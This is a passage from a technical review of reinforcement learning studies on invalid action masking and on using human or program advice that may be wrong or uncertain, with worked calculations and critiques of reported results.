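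| Probability without a mask | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Change in score if the first action earns +1, no mask | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Change in score if the first action earns +1, with a mask | +0.50 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Change in score if the third action earns −1, no mask | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.80 | +0.10 |

A penalty sharply lowers an invalid action's score, but only after the agent has tried the action. A mask prevents the agent from trying it, so the action's score in that state does not change. The network is therefore not directly trained to treat the action as invalid, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

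*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that the masked update is mathematically sound. In any state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem still applies.

### A card game with three kinds of help

*Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) uses a single-player version of a card game called The Game. The player must place 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99, on four piles. Two piles start at 1 and must rise, and two start at 100 and must fall, except that a card may go against the pile's direction if it differs from the top card by exactly 10. The player holds eight cards, which gives the agent 8 × 4 = 32 possible actions. The agent receives +0.1 for a valid move, −0.1 for an invalid one, and a final reward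 equal to the number of cards played.

One agent learned from these rewards alone, and three others also had help from a program. Spieker trained each version ten times, for 50 million frames in the card game. Spieker also tested all four approaches on a grid puzzle, where the agent has to collect 16 different items and then find the exit. Each new item earns 1/16 of a point, but an agent that picks up a duplicate loses a point and the attempt ends.

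| Agent | What the program does | Card game | Grid puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Nothing | Fourth | Fourth |
| Observation mask | Hides cards that fit on no pile, or shows duplicate items as walls | Third | First |
| Action replacement | Carries out a valid action in place of a bad one | Second | Third |
| Action mask | Removes bad actions before the agent chooses | First | Second |

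In the card game, the agent with the action mask led from the beginning and soon reached a high level. Replacing bad moves worked less well, even though the replacement was sensible, the valid card closest to the top of a pile. Spieker points out that this agent gets no signal that its move was replaced. If it chooses an invalid move and the program plays a good card instead, the agent credits the reward to the invalid move. Hiding cards helped least because most cards fit on at least one pile. A card fits on none only if it is lower than both rising piles and higher than both falling ones, which cannot happen until the piles have passed each other.

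The penalty in the card game was weak. It takes 11 invalid moves to cancel the 1.1 points gained from one extra card. Spieker tried no other penalty. The learning curves also include the penalties, which the masked agent never incurs, so it would score higher even if both agents played the same number of cards.

The penalty in the grid puzzle was severe and may have discouraged useful actions too. An agent that cannot yet tell new items from duplicates should pick one up only if the chance that it is new exceeds 16 in 17. Otherwise it should ignore the items and look for the exit. The average agent without help earned little more than the reward for reaching the exit, which is consistent with this calculation.

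The action mask stopped the agent from picking up duplicates, but it took effect only when the agent stood directly in front of one. Spieker suggests the agent could therefore still waste time walking towards items it didn't need. Showing duplicates as walls gave it less reason to approach them, and this version started more slowly but finished ahead.

### Harvesting on larger and larger maps

When Huang and Ontañón published their study in 2020, leading programs for the strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2 already used masks. Their developers had described the technique in only a few sentences, although the Dota 2 program had 1,837,080 possible actions. Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a small strategy game built for research.

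The agent's only task was to harvest resources within 200 steps. It earned 1 point when a worker collected a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. At each step, the agent first had to choose the map square whose unit should act. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random choice had a 1 in 8 chance of being valid on the smallest map and a 1 in 288 chance on the largest.

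The mask allowed only valid squares for this choice and for choosing a target to attack. It did not rule out other errors, such as harvesting in the wrong direction. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the table gives average points per game across four runs at the end of training.

| Map | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
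| 4 × 4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a mild penalty eventually worked as well as the mask. On the larger maps, every masked agent succeeded but no penalty worked. The masked agents reached 40 points after 9% of training on the smallest map and 18% on the largest, although the largest has 36 times as many squares.

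Huang and Ontañón stress that penalised agents struggled to find even their first reward. On the 10 × 10 map, finding it took them up to 3.4% of training, compared with 0.05% for masked agents, but that still left over 96% of training to learn from it. On the 16 × 16 map, penalised agents found their first reward slightly sooner than on the smallest map and still learned almost nothing.

Penalized agents also seem to have done badly because they learned to avoid the penalty without learning the task. By the end of training, most of them had almost stopped choosing invalid squares but hardly harvested anything. Huang and Ontañón think a penalty of 1 discouraged exploration. Removing the penalty did not help, since agents without one still made more than 180 invalid choices per game on the larger maps.

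The mask and the penalty use the same rule, but the mask gives the agent far more information. Masking narrows 576 squares to two before each choice, which supplies about 8.2 bits, while learning from the penalty whether one random choice was valid supplies about 0.03 bits.

In another version of the mask, agents chose only among valid squares, but the algorithm updated the network as if all squares had been available. These agents also scored about 40 points on the three larger maps, so blocking alone was enough for success here. But they needed 49% of training on the largest map instead of 18%, and their policies changed much more abruptly from one update to the next.

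When Huang and Ontañón switched off the mask after training, the agents kept 84% of their points on the smallest map and 43% on the largest. On the largest map, about a quarter of their choices were still valid, far more than chance would give. The agents had learned something about validity, probably because training raised the scores of the valid squares they used. Each error also did little harm, because an invalid action in µRTS only wastes a step. An agent that chose forbidden actions three times out of four would be useless where those actions do real damage.

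### Why an agent without a mask can unlearn a valid move

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) report that masking had become standard practice in strategy games and robotics. They wanted to explain why training without a mask goes wrong, since the earlier proof shows only that training with a mask is sound.

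Their explanation is that a network uses the same parameters for every state. Lowering an action's score in one state therefore also lowers it in states that look similar, which doesn't happen with a table of Q-values. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". Descending is impossible in the corridor, so every attempt wastes a step and training lowers the action's score. If the network represents the staircase much like the corridor, the score falls there too, and the agent almost never tries to descend when it reaches the staircase.

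Zabounidis and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. If all n actions start out equally likely, the probability of the suppressed action in the state the agent has not yet visited is at most

e^(−K)/n

K is the total reduction in the action's score carried over from the visited states. With 43 actions, the starting probability is about 0.023, and K = 5.5 is enough to lower it below 0.0001.

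The effect can occur without an explicit penalty, because an action that achieves nothing is already worse than a useful one. The theory implies that a penalty would speed up the suppression, which fits the poor results for the largest penalty in µRTS. The experiments did not test this, since invalid actions received a reward of 0 in one game and a default penalty of only 0.01 in the other.

Adding a bonus for keeping the policy random is a common remedy for lost exploration. In theory, this keeps the probability of every action at or above exp(−r/(β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward, β is the size of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. With r = 1 and two of the settings from the experiments, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this minimum is exp(−10,000), which is too small to protect exploration in practice.

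In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions of which usually only five to eight are valid, the probability that unmasked agents would descend at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. For masked agents, whose invalid moves were blocked, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

Even so, the final scores differed much less than in µRTS. Zabounidis and colleagues trained three kinds of network for a billion steps each:

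| Craftax score | No mask | Mask | Mask and validity predictor, tested with the true mask | Mask and validity predictor, tested with the predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent network | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Transformer hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Masking alone raised the score by 4 to 13%, so suppression mainly delayed the unmasked agents, which eventually reached staircases often enough to relearn the action. They trained for 2,000 times as many steps as the µRTS agents, some of which might also have recovered with more training.

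Agents trained with a mask alone scored −0.9 in Craftax once they lost the true mask, equivalent to losing nine points of health and achieving nothing. This drop was much worse than the one in µRTS. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute it to the network never having learned to tell valid states from invalid ones. But the test may exaggerate the problem. The results table lists these scores under "predicted masks", although the agents had no trained predictor. If the experimenters used an untrained one, it could have blocked useful actions.

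The validity predictor in the table is a set of extra network outputs that learn to predict which actions are valid. It was right about 99% of the time and prevented the collapse. But with predicted masks, two of the three networks scored slightly below those trained without any mask. Most of the gain in final score therefore depended on having the true mask when using the agent, although masked training still avoided the long delay.

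### Chess with a shrinking list of moves

A language model writes its move as text, so it has no fixed row of action scores to mask. *VAM* (Verbalized Action Masking; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the permitted moves in the prompt. This guides the model without blocking any moves, and the model receives a fixed penalty if it writes one that isn't permitted.

The list also shrinks during training:

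1. The model answers the same prompt eight times, choosing one move each time.
2. The chess engine Stockfish supplies a score for each permitted move, equal to the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw.
3. If none of the answers is the engine's best move, the program deletes the moves the model has chosen from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds.
4. The training algorithm makes answers that scored above their group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

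The deletions address a weakness of the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which learns only from differences in score within a group of answers. If all eight answers are the same move with a score of 0.5, the model learns nothing from them. If one answer scores 0.8 instead, that answer becomes more likely and the other seven less likely.

Shrinking the list also makes the best move easier to find. If there are 30 legal moves and the program deletes five after each round, a random guess has a 1 in 30 chance of being the best move in the first round and a 1 in 15 chance in the fourth. The program never deletes the best move, but it may delete good alternatives. This mask forces the model to try something new but, unlike the masks in the card game and µRTS, does not contain a person's knowledge of bad moves.

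Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One baseline used GRPO without the shrinking list, and they tried it with three rewards: the expected score, the probability of winning, and the move's rank among all legal moves. The expected score worked best. Another baseline learned by copying the model's own correct answers, drawn from eight sampled answers for each of 100,000 positions. Only 5.7% of the smaller model's answers and 8.9% of the larger model's were correct.

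On 10,000 new chess puzzles, with one attempt at each, models trained with VAM beat both baselines at both sizes. The smaller model trained with VAM also beat the larger one trained with ordinary GRPO. In full games against weak settings of Stockfish, the VAM-trained models made better moves, judged by how much each move worsened the engine's evaluation of the position.

The puzzle result is the stronger evidence, because VAM and GRPO trained on the same positions with the same budget of sampled answers. For the full games, VAM trained on positions from games against Stockfish, while the settings list no such opponent for the GRPO baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that training on game positions improved VAM's full-game play more than training on the fixed set did, so some of its lead over GRPO may come from the positions. All the reinforcement learning agents received a penalty for illegal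 moves, so the study shows the value of adding a shrinking list to the penalty, but not whether the list could replace it.

### Masks that contain rules of thumb

A person usually knows more than which actions are invalid. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) distinguish masks that remove invalid actions, masks that enforce provably optimal ones, and masks that keep the agent close to a rule of thumb. They tested them in three simulated business problems.

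In a car factory's paint shop, the agent stores cars in several lanes and tries to release them in an order that requires few colour changes. It earns 1 point for releasing a car in the current colour and, without a mask, loses 10 for an invalid action. The unmasked agent took 500,000 steps to reach a positive total, while the agent with invalid actions masked had one from the first episode. Part of that early difference is automatic, because a masked agent cannot incur the penalty.

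Further masks made the agent release a matching car whenever it could, which is provably optimal, and store cars behind others of the same colour, which is only a rule of thumb. Colour changes generally fell as the researchers added masks. With eight lanes of eight cars, the agent with all the masks needed about half as many colour changes as the unmasked agent, but the masks made almost no difference with two lanes of two cars.

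In the second problem, a company can switch off its air conditioning for 15 minutes up to three times a day to keep its electricity use below a limit of 1.24. The agent learns only at the end of the day whether it succeeded. The mask allows the agent to switch off the air conditioning only when the forecast for the next period is above a threshold.

| Days on which the agent succeeded | No mask, or threshold up to 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
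|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Forecast error of 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| Forecast error of 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

An untrained agent that switches off half the time uses up its three chances in about six periods, or an hour and a half, and almost never completes a successful day. The mask saves those chances for high loads. But a threshold of 1.2 is already close to the solution. Comparing the agent with a simple program that switched off whenever the forecast passed the threshold would have shown how much the agent had learned for itself.

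In the third problem, the agent manages a warehouse's stock and pays for items in storage and for missed sales. A traditional rule is to order enough to bring the stock, including deliveries on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask kept orders within 10 items of the rule's recommendation, and another allowed only orders at least as large as that recommendation.

| Average cost | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule's order |
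|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sale costs 1, fixed delivery time | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| Missed sale costs 1, random delivery time | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| Missed sale costs 4, fixed delivery time | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| Missed sale costs 4, random delivery time | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The masks lowered costs by 2 to 5% when missed sales were expensive and raised them by 4 to 16% when missed sales were cheap. The rule approaches the best policy as missed sales become more expensive, but it is not optimal when they are cheap. In that case, the mask that set a minimum order did the most harm, probably because the agent could order only in tens. If the target was 18 items and 17 were already in stock or on the way, the agent had to order ten more, bringing the total to 27.

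Stappert and colleagues describe training a single policy for each setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They did not try rewarding the agent for following the rule, and they recommend that future studies compare the two approaches. A reward would have let the agent break the rule whenever doing so saved more than the reward was worth.

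## When the guidance is wrong or uncertain

Stappert and colleagues tested masks that ruled out some of the orders a warehouse agent could place. The masks raised costs by up to 16% when the rule of thumb behind them did not suit the task, and more training could not have made the excluded orders available again. Teachers also give wrong scores, but an agent can usually recover from those.

### A wrong score and a wrong ban

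Suppose an agent keeps returning to a state with two actions, one worth 10 points and the other 6. Each action ends the attempt, and the agent's Q-values for both are already correct. It uses ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 and a learning rate α of 0.5. The teacher then mistakenly gives the better action a score of −10. Added to the 10 points from the task, this makes the reward 0, so the action's Q-value falls from 10 to 5 and the agent switches to the worse action.

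The agent still picks the better action by chance on 5% of its visits. The first time it does, the 10 points raise the Q-value to 7.5, and the agent switches back. This takes 20 visits on average, and the agent loses 4 points on 19 of them, or about 76 points in total.

If the teacher bans the better action instead, the agent loses 4 points on every visit, or 4,000 over 1,000 visits. It never tries the banned action, so it can't discover the mistake from experience. A wrong score does similar harm only if the teacher repeats it every time or the agent never explores.

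Leaving a bad action available usually does less harm than banning a good one, because the agent can try the bad action and learn to avoid it. A cautious teacher therefore removes only actions that are clearly worse, as the 2β pruning rule does. Banning more actions can be worthwhile when a mistake would be disastrous. If a bad action loses the agent 1,000 points, preventing it once makes up for 250 visits to a state where a good action is wrongly banned.

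### A harmless-looking rule about ladders

In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues trained an agent on Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. A program turned each screen into a few facts, such as whether the kangaroo was on a ladder or to the left of one. In the simplest version, with all the threats removed, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without help.

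In one experiment, an agent controlling a kangaroo was given a rule to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The rule was enforced by raising the Q-value of going up in those states. The agent began to climb down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in this loop.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the kangaroo is at the top of the first ladder, where walking on to the next one is worth 5. The true value of going up the first ladder is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the program raises this value to 6, stepping back down onto the ladder is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, more than the 5 for walking on.

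Even a small bonus can produce a large Q-value. The researchers' main method keeps the Q-value of the advised action at least δ above that of every other action in the state. Suppose the kangaroo can also wait on the ladder for one time step. Waiting is worth γ times the value of going up, so the value of going up must be at least δ more than γ times itself. It must therefore be at least δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

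The advice did harm because it worked like an added reward. A rule that made the agent go up without changing any Q-values would have given it no reason to climb down.

Golivand and colleagues compared several kinds of help by counting how many reference rules the trained agent followed. The language model GPT-5 wrote the rules. The comparison also included Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and must surface for oxygen.

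| Reference rules followed | Kangaroo, no threats | Kangaroo, with a monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Reward shaping | 100% | 25% | not tested |
| Advice given in advance | 100% | 25% | not tested |
| Reward shaping and advice in advance | 67% | 25% | not tested |
| Advice on request, action only | not tested | 75% | 44% |
| Advice on request, action and reasons | not tested | 100% | 75% |

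The table shows less harm than the ladder example suggests. Advice given in advance made the agent lose one rule out of three, and only when combined with reward shaping. The measure may also miss the loop, since an agent that steps down from the top and climbs back can still go up whenever it is on the ladder. The researchers report no game scores for the looping agent, so the example shows how a sensible rule can go wrong but not how much harm it does.

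### Asking only where the agent is uncertain

The agents in the last two rows of the table received no rules in advance. After every round of training, each agent played test games, and a program calculated the entropy of its policy in every state it visited. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. It is 2 bits if four actions are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The program then showed the expert the state with the highest entropy. The expert answered at most three questions in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest.

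The expert could also say which facts justified the advice. In one Seaquest state, the program listed eight facts about divers, depth, direction and oxygen. The expert advised moving up and selected only low oxygen as the reason, so the advice applied in every state with low oxygen. After 300,000 training steps, agents that received reasons scored 110 on average in Seaquest, compared with 40 for those told only the action. In Kangaroo the difference was small, 55 compared with 51.

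The rise from one rule to four in Kangaroo may mostly reflect whether the agent kept the advice, since three answers could have supplied exactly the three missing rules. Golivand and colleagues did not test advice on request in the version without threats, where the ladder rule had been harmful. They also did not compare questions about uncertain states with questions about randomly chosen ones. When Erskine and colleagues made that comparison for good-or-bad feedback, most of the benefit came from having any feedback at all.

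Having the agent ask for guidance where it is uncertain would not have fixed the ladder rule either, because the raised Q-value makes the agent confident on the ladder. Its entropy there is low, so it would not ask. Advice in Seaquest is also broad, like the ladder rule, for the same reasons that it is useful.

### Turning an opinion into a probability

In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David developed a way to use advice that the adviser says is uncertain. They applied it again in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*. In both studies, the agent has to cross a 12-by-12 grid with holes. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, and falling into a hole ends the attempt. Before training, the adviser rates some cells from −2 (avoid) to +2 (go there).

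The program processes each rating in three steps:

1. It splits the rating into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A rating of +2 puts everything except the uncertainty into belief, −2 puts it into disbelief, and 0 divides it equally.
2. It combines the opinion with the agent's probability of moving into the rated cell from each neighbouring cell. The formulas simplify to multiplying the odds of that move by (1 − d)/(1 − b).
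3. It rescales the probabilities of the four possible moves so that they add up to one.

Suppose the adviser rates a hole −2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, so b = 0 and d = 0.5. An untrained agent next to the hole moves into it with probability 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. The advice halves these odds to 1 to 6, a probability of 0.143. After rescaling, the agent moves into the hole with probability 0.16 and makes each of the other three moves with probability 0.28.

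The same calculation gives the chance of entering a cell at other levels of uncertainty, starting from 25%:

| Uncertainty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell rated −2 | 0% | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Cell rated +2 | 57% | 45% | 35% | 28% |

Completely certain negative advice therefore bans a move, which does the same permanent harm if the advice is wrong. Completely certain positive advice still leaves a 43% chance that the agent will make another move, so it can discover that the adviser was mistaken. Capping certainty just below 1 would keep every action possible.

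### Good advice at less than full strength

In the 2025 experiments, each agent made 10,000 attempts, and its total reward is the number of times it reached the goal. Agents without advice succeeded 698 times on average. The human adviser was one of the researchers. The experimenters assigned the same uncertainty to all the advice in a run.

| Uncertainty | Program, all cells | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
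|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

A person who rated about seven cells with full certainty raised the agents' number of successes more than elevenfold. But at an uncertainty of 0.8, one group of advised agents did slightly worse than agents without advice.

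Dagenais and David report that the advantage over the unadvised agent was not statistically significant at an uncertainty of 0.6 or more. If they compared these totals, that cannot be true for every column, because with 30 runs per condition and at most 10,000 successes per run, the gap between 5,094 and 698 would be significant no matter how much the runs varied.

The 2024 study also tested two advisers who each knew only part of the map and were less certain about cells farther from their own corner. When they were at the start and the goal and each rated 10% of the cells, the agent succeeded 7,552 times, compared with 607 without advice. When they were in the other two corners, it succeeded 4,925 times. Partial knowledge is therefore most useful when it covers the places the agent has to pass through.

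None of these experiments included deliberately wrong advice. Raising the uncertainty only weakened advice that was broadly right, so it could hardly help. Stating uncertainty is meant to limit the damage when the adviser is wrong, which works only if she is less certain about her mistakes than about her correct advice. Testing this would require some wrong ratings, given with high certainty in one group and low certainty in another.

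### Teachers who sometimes name the worst action

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, tested harmful advice, though with simulated teachers. The agent had to reach a goal on a grid, and the goal moved every ten attempts. Each of five teachers could guide the agent to one of the goal's locations, and the agent consulted the one for the current location. A teacher's availability was the chance that it gave advice at a given step, and its accuracy was the chance that this advice named the best action rather than the worst. The agent always followed the advice.

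| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 0.2 each | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 each | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1.0 each | 9.23 | 85.0% |

The last row contains an error. Success earns at most 10 points, so an agent that succeeds 85% of the time cannot average more than 8.5.

Mesto and Cruz conclude that a teacher's availability and accuracy both need to be at least 0.6. They tested accuracy only in steps of 0.2, so the true threshold could be anywhere from just above 0.4 to 0.6. A threshold near 0.5 would make sense on a grid, where the best action takes the agent one square closer to the goal and the worst usually takes it one square further away. A teacher who is always available and right 60% of the time moves the agent 0.2 squares closer per step on average, while one who is right half the time moves it no closer. If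 wrong advice were random instead of the worst possible, a less accurate teacher could still help.

### Advice that spreads to similar states

An agent that reuses stored advice in other states can repeat a teacher's mistake there. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) reuse advice in states that resemble the original one. An earlier version of the method sorted states into a few groups and applied each piece of advice to a whole group. For a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers, that version formed only two groups, so advice for one posture could spread to very different ones.

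The new version replaces the groups with a measure of similarity:

1. Before training, a neural network learns to predict a teacher's actions from the last 16 states. The researchers keep only the encoder, the part that compresses those states into a shorter list of numbers.
2. When the adviser names an action, the agent takes it and stores it with the encoder's output.
3. When the adviser is silent, the program looks for stored outputs very similar to the current one and selects the five closest.
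4. If the five stored actions agree well enough, the agent may reuse them. The chance of reuse starts at 80% and falls over time.

If the agent can only push left or right, it takes the action that at least three of the five memories recommend. If actions are continuous, such as the strength of a push, it takes the average of the five recommendations.

The adviser was a trained program that gave advice on half of the steps. The researchers counted how often the agent reused advice in four tasks, using two types of encoder:

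| Average number of reuses | Cart pole | Pendulum | Robot | Robot with speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state only | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of states | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder (LSTM) | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Encoder (Mamba) | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

Exact states almost never recur in these tasks, so storing advice is nearly useless without a way to generalize it. The agents with an encoder improved faster early in training, especially on the robot tasks. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of this advantage may come from the encoder's own training, because it had already learned from the teacher's actions. It would have been useful to compare these agents with one that kept the discarded part of the network, which could predict the teacher's action in any state without stored advice.

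Reusing advice also hurt performance when the original advice was correct. On the pendulum task, the agent's reward fell later in training, probably because the agent was averaging actions that no longer suited its situation. With the robot, a looser similarity threshold led to more reuse and faster early progress, but then kept the agent from settling on a good policy.

The agreement check should protect against some errors. If each of five memories has an independent 90% chance of being right and there are two possible actions, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Averaging protects less well. If four memories give the correct push of +2 and one gives −3, the agent pushes with +1, half the right strength.

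Liang and Cruz report a test with a 90% accurate adviser only for the robot, where the agent averages. Wrong advice still harmed the agent, much as it harmed agents using the other methods. The encoder measures whether two situations are alike but cannot detect bad advice. It also cannot make the adviser's errors independent, so a mistake repeated in every similar state will pass the check.

### Fading, correcting, weighting and asking

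The simplest safeguard is for the agent to follow stored advice less and less often. In the Mountain Car experiments by Bignold and colleagues, the agent that always followed stored directions got stuck. An otherwise identical agent that relied on the same kind of advice less over time did better than both that agent and one without advice. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) uses the same rule, starting with an 80% chance of following the advice.

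In the two-action example, suppose the agent initially follows wrong advice on 80% of its visits, and this chance shrinks by 1% after each visit. The agent then loses about 4 × 0.8/0.01 = 320 points because of the advice, however long it continues, while the loss from the ban has no limit. But good advice fades at the same rate, so fading too fast wastes the teacher's effort. Fading too slowly may have contributed to the late decline on the pendulum task, where Liang and Cruz deliberately slowed the fading.

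Overwriting the advice is faster when someone notices the problem. A teacher who corrects the two-action mistake after five visits limits the loss to 20 points. But she has to keep watching, and a correction may not change every copy of the advice. Krening and Feigh's agent, for example, stored spoken directions square by square.

Weighting by trust treats good and bad advice differently from the start. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024) tested it in a small grid game with a language model as the adviser. When the agent gave less weight to advice the model was uncertain about, the area under its reward curve was 45% larger than when the advice was faded out steadily. This is direct evidence that weighting can beat fading, but it comes from only one kind of game and an adviser whose uncertainty a program can measure.

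An agent can also estimate how much to trust an adviser from the adviser's record. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Erskine and colleagues built a program that learned from several experts who compared pairs of options. It reversed the judgements of an expert who was consistently wrong and largely ignored one who was wrong only some of the time. Reversal is risky because the same comparisons can be explained equally well by trusting the bad expert and reversing all the good ones. A stabilized version of the method avoided this mistake in all 200 runs of each test, while the standard version did so in only about 16 to 39% of runs. Reversal is also less useful when an adviser names an action, because ruling out one of seven actions still leaves six.

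Past reward can be a poor guide to which teacher an agent should trust. Mesto and Cruz had an agent choose the teacher with the highest total reward so far, and 93% of the time it chose the one who had trained with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. They attribute this to her small penalty for each step. But another teacher had an even smaller penalty and twice the reward for reaching the goal, so the explanation is incomplete. Totals also favour whichever teacher gets ahead early, since the agent then consults her more and gives the others little chance to catch up.

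An agent that asks for advice selectively receives fewer mistakes, but it still has no way to correct the ones it receives. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, an agent that asks three questions has a 73% chance of getting no wrong answers, while one that asks 50 has a chance of about 0.5%. Each answer matters more when there are so few, so Golivand and colleagues let their agent sometimes ignore stored advice and rely on it less over time.
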